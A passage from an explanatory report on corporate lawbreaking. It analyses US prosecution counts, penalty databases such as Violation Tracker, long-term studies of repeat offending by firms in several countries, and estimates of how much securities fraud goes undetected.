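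Suppose there are 1,000 large firms, and prosecutors reach 100 resolutions with them over ten years. Eighty-five firms have one resolution each, and five firms have three each. The five repeat offenders then account for 15% of the resolutions, but they are only 5.6% of the 90 firms with any resolution and 0.5% of all 1,000 firms. Their second and third resolutions alone make up 10% of the total.

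Claypool's numbers allow a similar calculation for real companies. If the 457 agreements outside the group of 38 each went to a different company, about 495 companies had agreements, and the 38 were 8% of them. The 36 that had appeared on the Forbes list would be less than 2% of its 2,000 places, over 27 years. That is far below 15%, though it is a low estimate of how many giant companies are repeat criminals, since it leaves out any with two convictions and no agreement, and any that prosecutors didn't catch. Many of the 2,000 also do most of their business outside the United States.

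The rule for what counts as an earlier offense matters just as much. From October 2021 the department told prosecutors to consider a company's whole history of misconduct, including civil and regulatory cases, foreign cases, and cases against its parent and affiliates. Nearly every very large company would have a record of misconduct under a rule that broad.

### Fewer cases and changing policies

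The number of convictions has fallen for most of this century. Federal courts sentenced 304 organizations in fiscal 2000 and 131 in 2017, according to US Sentencing Commission figures cited by Simpson. For fiscal 2024, the Commission's *Amount of Fine and Restitution Ordered for Sentenced Organizations* lists 80, which Public Citizen describes as the lowest number in three decades. Prosecutors also made 17 leniency agreements that year. Convictions and leniency agreements together fell from 1,007 in President Clinton's second term to 456 in President Biden's term.

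Public Citizen blames this on lenient policies. That seems a better explanation than American companies becoming twice as law-abiding, although the numbers alone cannot rule out some improvement in conduct.

The law firm Gibson Dunn, which defends companies in such cases, keeps a separate tally by calendar year. It includes guilty pleas, leniency agreements and publicly announced *declinations*, in which prosecutors decide not to charge a company, sometimes on condition that it gives up its profits from the offense. The firm's *Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update* (2026) counted 83 resolutions in 2023, 104 in 2024 and 74 in 2025. Only 14 of the 74 were deferred or non-prosecution agreements. The companies paid about $4.4 billion in 2025, roughly half as much as the year before. The firm thinks it is too early to judge the effect of the change of administration, because large investigations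 take years.

Policy on repeat offenders has changed too. In September 2022 Lisa Monaco, then deputy attorney general, warned that "frequent flyers" could not assume they would get another agreement. The Justice Department's rules began to discourage prosecutors from offering a second one, according to its *Promoting Corporate Criminal Accountability*. In 2023 the department decided that Ericsson, the Swedish telecommunications company, had broken a 2019 agreement over foreign bribery, and made the company plead guilty and pay another $206 million. In May 2025, under a new administration, the department's Criminal Division rewrote its enforcement policy to give clearer rewards to companies that report themselves and cooperate. The department also ended several monitorships early.

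Such changes affect the statistics even if companies behave as before. If prosecutors refuse second agreements, repeat offenders will move from the count of agreements to the count of guilty pleas. If a company reports its own crime and prosecutors decline the case without announcing it, the company will not appear in either count.

### Violation Tracker

Philip Mattera, one of the young researchers on the 1980 cover story, came away wanting a single source for such records, Fortune later reported. In 2015 he launched one, Violation Tracker, at the nonprofit watchdog Good Jobs First.

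By April 2024 the database held more than 600,000 cases since 2000, with penalties of just over $1 trillion. The cases came from about 500 federal, state and local agencies and prosecutors, and from more than 5,000 class actions and similar private lawsuits. The database leaves out penalties below $5,000, so it excludes warnings, which made up much of Clinard and Yeager's data. It assigns each case to the company's current parent where possible.

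Mattera and Standaert (2024), in *The High Cost of Misconduct*, found that 127 parent companies had each paid more than $1 billion in penalties. They measured repeat offending in more serious cases by counting penalties of $1 million or more. Twenty-four parents had at least 50 of these, and six had more than 100. All six were banks, and Bank of America had the most, with 225. More than 500 parents had paid criminal penalties.

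Violation Tracker includes only companies with a penalty, so it cannot by itself show what share of companies offend. *Sanctioning corporate crime* (Burns, Lynch and Smith, 2024) avoided this problem by starting with the 50 companies with the highest revenue in the United States and looking up their fines from 2016 to 2020. The companies averaged about 12 violations a year, and all 50 were repeat offenders within the five years.

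Two violations in five years is a very low threshold for a repeat offender. The average company had 12 violations a year, or about 60 over the period. Even a company with a tenth of that rate could expect six, and if they occurred at random, its chance of having fewer than two would be only about 2%. Companies of this size may run thousands of stores, plants or branches, and a single fine of a few thousand dollars can count as a violation. The result shows that the very largest companies all break some rule repeatedly, but Ross's 11% is a better guide to how many do so seriously.

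### Why dollars are more concentrated than cases

Good Jobs First announced in 2017, when the database held 300,000 entries, that about 2,800 large parent companies had incurred 95% of the penalty dollars. Those companies were about 1.4% of the penalized businesses, and some 200,000 smaller businesses had incurred the other 5%. The 2,800 were large companies, so they presumably also had a large share of the country's sales and employees. This often-quoted comparison would be more informative if it included their share of the cases, which must be lower than 95%.

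In the 2024 figures, the ten parent companies with the largest penalties had paid $339 billion, about a third of the total, in only 2,070 cases, about one in 300. Their penalties averaged $164 million per case, compared with about $1.1 million in all other cases. Together with the 117 other parents that had more than $1 billion in penalties, they accounted for at least 45% of the dollars.

Part of the explanation is that agencies charge very different prices for different offenses. These shares and averages follow from the totals that Mattera and Standaert published:

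| Type of offense | Share of cases | Share of dollars | Average penalty ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 1.7% | 29% | 26.1 |
| Competition | 0.7% | 15% | 33.3 |
| Consumer protection | 4.0% | 15% | 5.9 |
| Environment | 14% | 13% | 1.5 |
| Safety | 50% | 11% | 0.3 |
| Healthcare | 6.5% | 8% | 2.0 |
| Government contracting | 0.6% | 6% | 14.6 |
| Employment | 23% | 4% | 0.3 |
| Other | 0.2% | 0.6% | 4.0 |

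The workplace safety agency accounts for more than a third of all the cases but only $3.3 billion of the $1 trillion, because its fines are low. Each of the big railroads has more than 1,000 entries, because their regulator imposes many small penalties, but none is among the ten companies with the largest total penalties. Companies whose regulators bring many small cases therefore rank higher by number of cases, while banks rank higher by dollars. Neither ranking is a pure measure of harm, since the penalty for an unsafe factory that kills someone can be smaller than the penalty for a misleading bond prospectus.

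Penalties also vary enormously within a single type of offense. *Exploring corporate violations through public data* (Oberheim, Davies and colleagues, 2025) reports that in US financial cases from 2010 to 2023, the average penalty was $30.2 million but the median was $150,000. The largest was $13 billion, about 8% of the total for the 5,508 cases with available amounts. A few cases therefore determine which companies have the highest penalty totals.

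The ten largest scandals, led by the securities and mortgage abuses behind the 2008 financial crisis, account for about half of all penalty dollars. Most of BP's $36 billion in penalties came from the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, and nearly all of Volkswagen's $26 billion came from cheating on emissions tests. Each company had more than 100 cases, but neither would rank near the top by total penalties without that one scandal. A high total can therefore reflect one enormously harmful act rather than a habit of breaking the law.

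Mergers increase the concentration further. About $77 billion of Bank of America's $87 billion in penalties was for toxic securities and mortgage abuses, and much of that conduct took place at Countrywide and Merrill Lynch, which it took over during the financial crisis. The total for UBS likewise includes cases against Credit Suisse, which it acquired later. Assigning these penalties to the current parent makes sense for identifying who is now liable, but it is misleading as a record of how one organization behaved, because it can combine several separate offenders into one.

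Finally, one settlement may cover many violations. Oberheim and colleagues note that when a regulator issues a single penalty for several breaches, Violation Tracker has only one entry. A bank that misled thousands of investors might have one case with a huge penalty, while a manufacturer fined separately for each unsafe machine has many cases with small penalties. This makes cases look less concentrated than the underlying violations, but doesn't affect the dollar totals.

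### What the database can and cannot show

Oberheim and colleagues tested how much researchers can learn from Violation Tracker by comparing financial offenses in its American and British versions. They found that it worked well for showing what regulators penalize. In the United States, 68% of the financial violations concerned investor protection. In Britain, 62% were tax violations and 32% involved weak controls against money laundering.

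Trends in case counts can reflect changes in enforcement rather than in lawbreaking. British money-laundering cases were rare until 2020 and then rose sharply, with 419 in 2023, of which 276 were in real estate. A change in enforcement is a much more likely explanation than property firms suddenly becoming careless about money laundering. Oberheim and colleagues suggest that differences between the two countries may reflect official priorities and reporting practices.

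American penalties grew from about $7 billion a year in the early 2000s to more than $50 billion in recent years. The growth could come from more lawbreaking, tougher regulators, larger companies or better record-keeping, and the totals don't show how much each contributed. The rise alone therefore doesn't establish that the whole period was a continuous corporate crime wave, as Mattera and Standaert call it. They also see no indication that penalties deter, and the record of repeat offenders does make deterrence look weak.

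Oberheim and colleagues tried to link the violations of 2023 to each company's revenue, assets and international reach, but judged their regression results too unreliable to interpret. Of 342 violations in the American financial industry, only 119 involved companies with public annual or financial reports, and many of those reports lacked a figure for revenue. The British group had 13 violations, with revenue missing for nine. Explaining why some companies offend also requires data on companies that did not, which Violation Tracker does not include.

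## Studies covering many years of firms' records

Unlike Violation Tracker, most long-term studies of corporate lawbreaking start with a list of companies, whether or not those companies have offended. Researchers then search at least five years of each company's records for violations. The share of companies with a violation ranges from 15% to 94% across these studies. The findings on concentration are much more consistent. In nearly all the studies, a minority of firms accounts for a large share of the violations. However, the firms in that minority change over the years.

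### What a longer record adds

Clinard and Yeager could identify the 38 manufacturers with the most violations in 1975 and 1976, but they could not tell whether the same 38 would have had the most ten years earlier or later. A company with a dozen cases in two years may have offended at that rate for decades, or it may have had one leaking refinery that it later repaired.

Records covering many years can show how a firm's lawbreaking changes, provided that the researcher keeps track of when the violations happened. *Longitudinal patterns of regulatory violations in chemical corporations* (Kluin, Blokland and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with imaginary firms that have the same total over several years. One firm's violations rise, another's fall and a third's stay level. An inspector who knew only the totals would treat all three alike, although the rising firm needs attention now and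 the falling one may have solved its problem. A steady gap between two firms suggests a cause that rarely changes, such as their industry, while a rise or fall within one firm suggests a recent change, perhaps in its management or finances.

Of the 33 long-term studies in the 2026 review by Kluin and colleagues, only 15 compared firms with their own past, and only four grouped firms by how their violations changed over time. The reviewers note that the data rarely go back to a firm's founding, so the first violation on record may not be the firm's first.

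### How trajectory modeling sorts firms

These four studies used *group-based trajectory modeling*, a statistical method that criminologists had already applied to the careers of individual offenders. The method starts with a table that has a row for each firm, a column for each year, and the number of violations in each cell. The researcher picks a number of groups, say two, and assumes that every firm belongs to one of them. Each group has a curve showing the average number of violations a member would have in each year. A computer adjusts the curves and the group sizes to make the records in the table as probable as possible.

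The model then calculates which group each firm most likely belongs to. Suppose that firms in a "steady" group average one violation a year for three years, while firms in a "falling" group average 3 in the first year, 1 in the second and 0.2 in the third. One firm had 3 violations, then 1, then none. Under the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for random counts, a steady firm would have this record 0.8% of the time and a falling firm 6.7% of the time. If the two groups are equally large, the firm has an 89% chance of belonging to the falling group. If only one firm in five is a falling one, the chance is 67%. The model assigns the firm to the falling group in both cases.

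The researcher repeats this with three groups, four groups and so on. Extra groups bring the curves closer to the data even when the closer fit reflects only noise, so researchers compare the results using a score that includes a penalty for each added group. For the chemical firms, Kluin and colleagues tried one to nine groups and chose seven.

The groups summarize the data and may not correspond to separate kinds of firm. The method can divide firms into groups even if they differ only by degree, with no gaps between them. A firm that happened to have two bad years at the start of the period looks much like a firm that reformed, so the model may place both in the same falling group. Sparse data is also a problem. About 7% of the Dutch chemical firms had only one inspection, so the model had to place them by their level in a single year.

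### Large American companies

Simpson, Layana and Galvin applied the method to 3,385 US companies from the S&P 1500 stock index in their book chapter *Patterns of corporate life-course offending* (2026, though some works date it to 2025). They counted alleged accounting fraud, bribery, anticompetitive behavior and environmental offenses from 1996 to 2013, and included criminal, civil and administrative cases as soon as an agency began them. Even so, only 15.4% of the companies, or about 520, had any incident. Those companies had between 1 and 138 incidents each.

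The model sorted the companies into three groups. Nearly 85% never or almost never offended, 12.5% offended occasionally, at a low yearly rate, and 2.9%, or about 100 companies, offended often at first and much less later. The occasional and frequent groups together make up 15.4% of companies, the same as the share with any incident, so the largest group presumably consists almost entirely of companies with no recorded incidents. Roughly one in five companies with an incident belonged to the frequent group.

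The 15.4% is close to Ross's 11% for serious crimes in the 1970s, and far below the 60% that Clinard and Yeager found in only two years. Much of the gap with Clinard and Yeager arises because the 15.4% leaves out unsafe products, workplace safety, wages and discrimination. Product and labor violations made up half of the manufacturers' total in their survey. Unlike Ross's 11%, though, the 15.4% is not a rate of serious crime. Simpson's collection of federal cases, which covers almost the same years and kinds of offense and probably comes from the same project, includes very few criminal cases.

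Many of these companies also spent much less than 18 years in the index. The index holds 1,500 companies at a time, and 3,385 were members at some point during the 18 years, so the average company stayed for about eight years.

*Profiling* (Kedia, Luo and Rajgopal, 2017) examines whether companies that break other rules are also more likely to misstate their accounts. It uses federal data for 1994 to 2011 on 12,578 listed US companies, of which 4,621 (36.7%) had at least one year of "noncompliance". Two later publications misreport the sample size. The chemical study by Kluin and colleagues gives 12,587, which swaps two digits. The 2026 review gives 4,621, which counts only the companies with a noncompliant year and could lead a reader to conclude that every company in the sample had offended.

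Noncompliance here covers product recalls and warning letters from the Food and Drug Administration, investigations of antitrust violations and deceptive practices, and violations of the laws on workplace safety, wages and discrimination. Kedia and colleagues measured environmental noncompliance by the amount of toxic chemicals that factories reported releasing, relative to the company's sales, because the Environmental Protection Agency does not state what amount would be a violation. A company could apparently count as noncompliant even if its factories' releases were lawful. The share of companies with an actual violation on record is therefore probably lower than 36.7%, and may be much lower.

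How long a company spent in the data also matters here. Business services, the industry with the most noncompliant years, had 1,877 companies. The 779 that were noncompliant at least once spent an average of 8.6 years in the data, while the other 1,098 averaged 4.4. Some of those 1,098 may have no noncompliant years simply because they went public late or disappeared early.

### Dutch inspection records

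In the Netherlands, researchers have used the results of routine inspections, which include firms not suspected of wrongdoing. The European Union's Seveso directive, which aims to prevent major chemical accidents, applies to sites that hold more than a set amount of dangerous substances. A team from several agencies visits each of these firms every one to three years, depending on the risk.

Kluin and colleagues analyzed 5,975 inspections of 567 such firms from 2007 to 2021. Inspectors found 11,079 violations of rules on safety, working conditions and the environment, an average of 19.5 per firm. They found at least one violation at 93.8% of the firms. The 11.1% of firms with more than 40 violations accounted for 33.6% of the total. More frequent inspections do not seem to explain all of this concentration.

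Violations were less concentrated here than among Clinard and Yeager's manufacturers, where 8% of the firms had about half of the violations. The difference is partly arithmetic, because the worst firms account for a smaller share of the total when nearly every firm has several violations.

The seven trajectory groups show how differently firms with similar totals could behave. (The paths refer to the average number of violations per inspection in each year, and the last column to the whole period.)

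| Path of the group | Firms | Share of firms | Share of violations | Violations per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, rising slightly | 105 | 19% | 6% | 6 |
| Low, falling | 95 | 17% | 7% | 8 |
| Level, at about 1.7 | 138 | 24% | 24% | 19 |
| Intermediate, falling | 73 | 13% | 15% | 23 |
| High, falling from about 5 to 2 | 87 | 15% | 25% | 32 |
| Rising from about 1 to more than 5 | 36 | 6% | 10% | 31 |
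| Highest at first, falling from about 9 to 3 | 33 | 6% | 13% | 43 |

Over the whole period, the 36 firms whose violations rose and the 87 whose violations fell from about five to two had almost the same number of violations per firm. But by 2021, the 36 had gone from nearly the lowest rate of any group to the highest. Neither the type of chemical business nor the amount of dangerous material a firm was allowed to hold predicted which group it belonged to. Kluin and colleagues had no data on the firms' size, finances or management, so they could not say why some improved and others got worse.

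Meester, Kluin and colleagues (2025), in *Corporate offending in Dutch inland shipping*, studied inspection records for 4,036 shipping companies from 2015 to 2020. Of these companies, 66.2% had at least one violation. The worst 9.6%, roughly 390 companies, had 49.4% of all violations. They averaged 18 each, compared with two for the rest.

Meester and colleagues found four groups of companies. Most companies had consistently low counts and a small minority had consistently high ones, while the others' counts rose or fell. When they analyzed individual ships instead, no group had high counts throughout, possibly because a company's count includes all of its ships, so a large fleet could keep the total high even if no single ship had a high count for long. As with the chemical firms, the groups differed only slightly in their other characteristics.

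### Sweden, Britain and Australia

Three studies from other countries also found that a few firms accounted for many of the violations. The Swedish criminologist Tage Alalehto counted criminal, civil and administrative court decisions against 70 of Sweden's highest-ranked companies from 1999 to 2008. More than 85% had at least one violation, and five companies (about 7%) had more than 30 each. Sutherland found a similar result for 70 American corporations, though over 45 years rather than ten.

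Ben Hunter studied 2,952 British companies with concluded cases for environmental offenses from 2000 to 2016. According to Kluin and colleagues, 528 of them committed half of the violations, 2,442 out of 4,866. That leaves 2,424 violations for the other 2,424 companies (82%), or one each, so the 528 are almost certainly all of the repeat offenders in the data. They averaged 4.6 violations each. The sample seems to include only offenders, so it cannot show how common environmental offenses are among British companies.

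*Corporate offending in Australia* (Bartlett, Ransley and Forrester, 2020) covers 33 of the country's largest corporations and their subsidiaries from 2010 to 2015. Fewer than half of the 11 industry sectors contained any offenders. One-third of the offending corporate groups accounted for 76.4% of the offenses, and the offenses would look even more concentrated if the calculation included the groups that had none. Most of the data came from the four national regulators for securities, competition, tax and employment. Australia's states and territories have their own agencies for the environment and workplace safety, so a company could have a poor record in those areas without appearing among the offenders.

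The table puts the seven studies side by side, in order of participation where they measured it:

| Study | Sample | Years | Offenses counted | Participation | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues | 3,385 large US firms | 1996–2013 | Accounting fraud, bribery, anticompetitive behavior and environmental offenses (cases begun) | 15.4% | 2.9% of firms were in the frequent group |
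| Kedia and colleagues | 12,578 listed US firms | 1994–2011 | Federal product, antitrust and labor actions, plus toxic releases | 36.7% | Worst group noncompliant in 81% of years |
| Meester and colleagues | 4,036 Dutch shipping firms | 2015–2020 | Violations found by inspectors | 66.2% | 9.6% of firms had 49.4% |
| Alalehto | 70 large Swedish firms | 1999–2008 | Criminal, civil and administrative court decisions | Over 85% | About 7% of firms had more than 30 each |
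| Kluin and colleagues | 567 Dutch chemical firms | 2007–2021 | Safety, labor and environmental violations found by inspectors | 93.8% | 11.1% of firms had 33.6% |
| Hunter | 2,952 British firms | 2000–2016 | Environmental offenses (cases concluded) | Offenders only | 17.9% of firms had 50.2% |
| Bartlett and colleagues | 33 large Australian corporate groups | 2010–2015 | Criminal, civil and regulatory offenses | Offenders in fewer than half of 11 sectors | One-third of offending groups had 76.4% |

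The concentration figures use different cut-offs, so they can't be ranked against each other. The 9.6% of Dutch shipping companies and the 17.9% of British companies each accounted for about half of the violations in their study, but the British figure leaves out every company without an offense. Including those companies would make the 528 repeat offenders a much smaller share of companies.

### Why participation runs from 15% to 94%

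The length of the studies cannot explain the differences in this table, even though a longer period gives every firm more time to offend. The lowest figure comes from an 18-year study, while the 66% figure for shipping companies covers about a third of that time.

Differences in what the researchers counted matter much more. In the Dutch chemical data, drinking coffee in a room where people work with dangerous substances counts as one violation, and so does gross neglect of safety rules that leads to a devastating fire. Kluin and colleagues give this example and explain that the inspection agencies had only recently begun to record how serious a violation was. The American study by Simpson and colleagues includes an incident only if an agency opened a case for one of a few kinds of offense, so it would leave out almost all minor lapses in a storage room.

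Routine inspection further raises the share of firms with a recorded violation. Inspectors found at least one violation on 56% of their visits to the chemical firms. If each visit independently had that chance of finding one, three visits would find a violation at 92% of the firms, and ten visits, about the average, would find one at practically all of them. The actual figure of 93.8% is a little lower because some firms did better than average and some had only one or two inspections. This figure mainly shows that hardly any firm can pass a long series of detailed inspections without a single fault. Officials don't check companies for fraud or price-fixing every year or two, and most companies never face an investigation.

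The choice of firms can also raise or lower participation. Alalehto's 70 companies were among the largest in Sweden, and large companies have more opportunities to offend and more officials watching them. Kedia and colleagues' sample includes thousands of small companies, which should lower participation, but the rate was still more than twice as high as in the other American study, which covers a period of the same length. The longer list of offenses and the inclusion of toxic releases evidently outweighed the effect of company size.

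The figures are consistent with each other. Most firms in a closely inspected industry break some rule within a few years, while most listed American companies go many years without a known case of fraud, bribery, anticompetitive behavior or environmental crime. The 15.4% is the more useful measure of how common serious lawbreaking is, because the Dutch percentages include so many small faults. But it also mixes serious and minor cases, and it excludes offenses that no agency discovered.

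Few of the long studies separate serious from minor violations. A study by Sally Simpson and Natalie Schell, described in the 2026 review, used official labels for workplace safety violations at 55 American paper, oil and steel companies from 1990 to 2000. Regulators had labeled most of the violations either "serious" or "other". Willful and repeat violations, together with some that regulators had not classified, made up only 12%. Deliberate defiance therefore seems to have been uncommon among the violations inspectors caught, although inspectors may have avoided the label "willful" where they could not prove it.

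### Whether high-rate firms stay high

Several of the studies in the 2026 review found that companies with past violations were more likely than others to offend again, and this holds to some extent across different areas of law. Kedia and colleagues found that when a company's record of past noncompliance was one standard deviation worse than average, the SEC was later 25% more likely to take enforcement action over its accounts, and the company was 12.5% more likely to have to restate them.

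These percentages are relative increases in small risks. The SEC's actions covered 476 company-years in a sample of about 58,000, or 0.8%, so a 25% increase brings the yearly risk to about 1%. A bad record on safety or antitrust is a warning sign, but the great majority of companies with such a record had no accounting case in a given year. SEC officials told Kedia and colleagues that they relied mainly on tips from whistleblowers and did not use a database of other violations. That makes it less likely that the SEC had just looked harder at known offenders.

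In the same study, "repeat offenders" were in violation in 81% of the years, compared with 10% for "sporadic offenders". This is weaker evidence of persistence than it seems, because Kedia and colleagues had sorted the companies into these groups by their average noncompliance over five years. Companies with many bad years were bound to be classed as repeat offenders. Including toxic releases probably raises the 81% figure too, since a factory that emits a chemical in one year will usually emit it in the next.

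Comparing a company with its own past gives a more hopeful picture. In Simpson and Schell's data, companies that had more safety violations than others in the past also had more later on. But each company had fewer violations than before in the years after it was caught, though it could still have more than its competitors.

The trajectory studies also found that frequent offenders' violations usually fell over time. More than three-quarters of the Dutch chemical firms with the most violations were in groups whose violations fell, and only 13% were in a group whose violations rose. Violations also fell steeply among the American companies that were frequent offenders. The Dutch shipping companies were the only ones with a group whose violations stayed high throughout, over a period of about five years.

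Some of this decline may not reflect better behavior. In the chemical industry, the average number of violations per inspection fell from 2.9 in 2008 to 1.7 in 2021, but inspectors were covering fewer topics per visit by then, and violations per topic hardly changed (0.36 and 0.33). Since the trajectory model used violations per inspection, narrower inspections must account for part of the fall. They cannot explain why 36 firms got steadily worse over the same years. The American decline may also partly reflect changes in enforcement, because those data include an incident only if an agency decided to open a case.

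Simpson gives two explanations for why some firms keep offending. One is that firms differ in lasting ways, for example because their founders were unethical or because their market rewards risk-taking. The other is that getting into trouble changes what a firm does next. A penalty might frighten its managers into obeying the law, or the costs and lost business might weaken the firm until breaking the law looks like the only way to survive. Simpson cites signs of both in an earlier study of the Dutch chemical industry, whereas American workplace safety data fit the idea that firms respond to punishment.

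The wider evidence on punishment is mixed. Some studies in the 2026 review found that new laws or criminal sanctions reduced reoffending, while Hunter and others found that sanctions made little difference to environmental offenders. A change of leadership may help, since companies in a study of antitrust cases against 43 American manufacturers tended to offend less after replacing their chief executive.

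It is also unclear whether firms grow out of offending, as most individual criminals do. Hunter found that companies that were young at their first environmental offense were more likely to reoffend. Kedia and colleagues found that noncompliant companies were older than clean ones. The reviewers write that this relationship reversed once the analysis controlled for other factors, but the controlled analysis concerned misreported accounts rather than noncompliance, so both results can be true.

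It is also unclear whether the worst firms break many kinds of rules or only one. The earlier Dutch study found that chemical firms with many violations broke a variety of rules, and the link between noncompliance and misreported accounts suggests the same. The reviewers also cite an index of variety calculated from Clinard and Yeager's data, which was lowest for oil refining and metal manufacturing (0.42) and above 0.9 for clothing and metal products. But the index measures variety within an industry, so an industry in which one firm pollutes and another fixes prices would score high even if each firm broke only one kind of rule.

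Meester and colleagues describe the uneven distribution of offending among shipping companies as "in constant motion" and advise regulators to update their list of targets regularly. A concentration figure likewise describes only one period. The companies responsible for half of the violations from 2015 to 2020 made up 9.6% of the industry, but over a longer period a larger share would probably spend a few years among the worst, as some companies improved and others got worse.

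## Estimates of violations that are never detected

Official records contain only the violations that someone noticed. To estimate the rest, researchers need a *detection rate*, the share of actual violations that authorities learn about. If agencies record 30 violations and the detection rate is 25%, companies committed 120. The detection rate is hard to find because nobody can count the 90 unrecorded violations. The best-known estimate concerns securities fraud (misleading investors) and relies on a chance historical event.

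### The collapse of Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen was one of the five biggest American accounting firms, and in 2001 it audited about a fifth of the country's large listed companies. Its clients included the energy company Enron, whose false accounts came to light that autumn. The scandal destroyed Andersen, and its clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reason to examine the companies' books closely. Journalists, investors and short sellers (traders who profit when a share price falls) were also looking for similar frauds among Andersen's other clients.

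*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses this extra scrutiny to estimate how much fraud normally stays hidden. It compares 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other US public companies, all with more than $750 million in assets, by counting the frauds in each group that began before November 30, 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Nobody had foreseen the scandal, so the extra scrutiny could not have deterred frauds already under way.

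Suppose that 6% of the companies in both groups were committing fraud, and that the scrutiny exposed every fraud among the former clients. Then 6% of the former clients would have an exposed fraud. If only 2% of the other companies had one, ordinary scrutiny must have caught a third of the frauds. The true share of fraudulent companies cancels out, so nobody needs to know it:

$$\text{detection rate} = \frac{\text{share of other companies with an exposed fraud}}{\text{share of former Andersen clients with an exposed fraud}}$$

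Dyck and colleagues did this for four overlapping kinds of misconduct. The case numbers in this table follow from the totals and ratios that they published:

| Kind of misconduct | Cases among 353 former clients | Cases among 2,404 others | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud exposed by an auditor | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 0.29 |
| Restated accounts, excluding clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 0.34 |
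| Securities fraud alleged in shareholder lawsuits | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 0.47 |
| Accounting cases brought by the SEC | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 0.52 |

Their best estimate is 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45. It combines the auditor-exposed frauds with the restatements, because new auditors were well placed to find false accounts but much less likely to find a price-fixing scheme. When the Justice Department charged the auction house Sotheby's with fixing prices, its shareholders sued because the company had not told them how much of its revenue depended on the scheme. The omission counts as securities fraud, although the accounts themselves broke no rule.

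### What the estimate of one-third assumes

The method would exaggerate hidden fraud if Andersen's clients had been unusually dishonest to begin with. Dyck and colleagues compared them with other companies on eight measures for 1998 to 2000 and found no sign of this. Andersen's clients looked slightly better on some measures.

The former clients included more utilities and fewer banks than the other companies, so Dyck and colleagues repeated the calculation leaving out one industry or region at a time. The detection rate for restatements stayed between 0.30 and 0.40. The rate for auditor-exposed fraud was less stable. It rose from 0.29 to 0.59 without communications and transport companies, and the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant. There were only seven such frauds among the former clients, so a few companies can change the result substantially.

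The method also assumes that the scrutiny exposed every fraud among the former clients, which is very unlikely. By one estimate, about a quarter of these clients kept their old audit partner, who had moved to another accounting firm. If the scrutiny exposed only 80% of the frauds, the true detection rate was 0.27 instead of 0.33. The Enron scandal probably also made auditors and regulators more suspicious of other companies, so even ordinary scrutiny in 2002 and 2003 may have been stricter than usual. Both problems inflate the estimated detection rate, so Dyck and colleagues describe their estimate of the undetected share as a lower bound.

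The estimate is a lower bound only if the exposed cases were real violations and would otherwise have stayed hidden. The lawsuits were settled, so no court decided whether anyone had meant to deceive. A nervous new auditor may also have demanded restatements over judgments that Andersen could have defended.

Dyck and colleagues also checked whether the scrutiny only brought forward discoveries that were coming anyway. If so, the former clients should have had fewer frauds left to find in the following years. From 2004 to 2006, both groups had similar rates of restatements and SEC cases. Shareholder lawsuits were still more common among the former clients (10 cases at 314 companies, against 43 at 2,131), but chance could explain a difference of that size.

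### From 3% to 10%

Between 1998 and 2005, an average of 3.39% of large companies were, at any given time, committing a securities fraud that later led to a shareholder lawsuit. Dividing by the detection rate gives the share committing any such fraud, whether or not it came to light:

$$\frac{3.39\%}{0.332} = 10.2\%$$

This is the source of the widely quoted claim that 10% of large American public companies commit securities fraud in an average year. The two ends of the interval for the detection rate give about 7.5% and 14%, which Dyck and colleagues report as 7% to 14%. An earlier draft, *How Pervasive is Corporate Fraud?* (2021), gave 11%.

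The 10% is the share of companies with a fraud in progress in a given year, not the share starting a new one. Because the known frauds lasted almost two years on average, many companies count in more than one year. The rate also moved with the economy, falling from 14.6% in 2000–2001, around the end of the technology boom, to 7.0% in 2004–2005.

The calculation combines a figure from shareholder lawsuits (3.39%) with a detection rate from auditors and restatements (0.33). Using the lawsuits' own detection rate of 0.47 gives 7.2%. Dyck and colleagues prefer 0.33 because the new auditors could not have found every kind of fraud that shareholders sue over. But this assumes that a hidden price-fixing scheme is detected as often as false accounts are. In an earlier dataset of theirs, 35% of the securities frauds were failures to disclose some other breach of the law. For securities fraud as a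 whole, 7% seems about as defensible as 10%.

What counts as fraud matters even more:

| Kind of misconduct | Companies whose misconduct later came to light | Estimated total, using its own detection rate | Estimated total, using 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud exposed by an auditor | 0.8% | 2.8% | 2.5% |
| Accounting cases brought by the SEC | 2.6% | 5.1% | 8.0% |
| Securities fraud alleged in shareholder lawsuits | 3.4% | 7.2% | 10.2% |
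| Restated accounts, excluding clerical errors | 13.5% | 40.0% | 40.6% |

The same method implies that 2.5% or 41% of large companies are misbehaving in a typical year, depending on how misbehavior is defined. Dyck and colleagues warn against treating the 41% as a rate of severe misreporting, since many restatements correct minor mistakes. The lawsuit count is a closer measure of serious misconduct because it excludes cases that were dismissed or settled for less than $3 million.

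No other auditor of Andersen's size has collapsed since, so most other estimates come from statistical models. In *The prevalence and price distorting effects of undetected financial misrepresentation*, Alawadhi, Karpoff and colleagues (2020) trained models to recognize companies that regulators had punished for false accounts, then applied them to listed companies in general. In a 2023 update, they estimated that 22.3% of listed companies were misreporting in an average year in ways that regulators could punish, and that only 3.5% of companies that started misreporting would ever face a penalty.

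The 3.5% and the one-third do not contradict each other, because a penalty from a regulator is a much rarer event than a lawsuit or a restatement. The 22.3% is harder to assess. When the models compared a punished company with an unpunished one, they gave the punished company the higher score 78% of the time. That is respectable, but a model trained on known offenders cannot tell a hidden offender from an honest company that resembles one. Most of the other estimates that Dyck and colleagues list range from 10% to 18%. One model implied that 73% of chief executives manipulate their companies' accounts and that only 6% of the manipulation is detected.

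Simpson and colleagues found that 15.4% of large American companies had a recorded incident over 18 years. Even if only a third of violations are detected, the true share of companies with any violation could be well below three times that, or 46%. The detection rate applies to each violation, so a company that commits several will probably have at least one detected. With six violations, each with a one-in-three chance of detection, a company has a 91% chance of at least one on its record. Most of the worst offenders are therefore already in the 15.4%.

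### What companies find in their own files

Companies usually keep the results of investigations of their own employees confidential, but Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School persuaded three Fortune 500 companies to share theirs. *The Frequency of Corporate Misconduct* (Soltes, 2019) compares these results with the public record, which makes misconduct look rare. In a given year, a public company had a 0.5% chance of a criminal sanction from the Justice Department, a 1.1% chance of an SEC action over its accounts, and a nearly 5% chance of a securities lawsuit.

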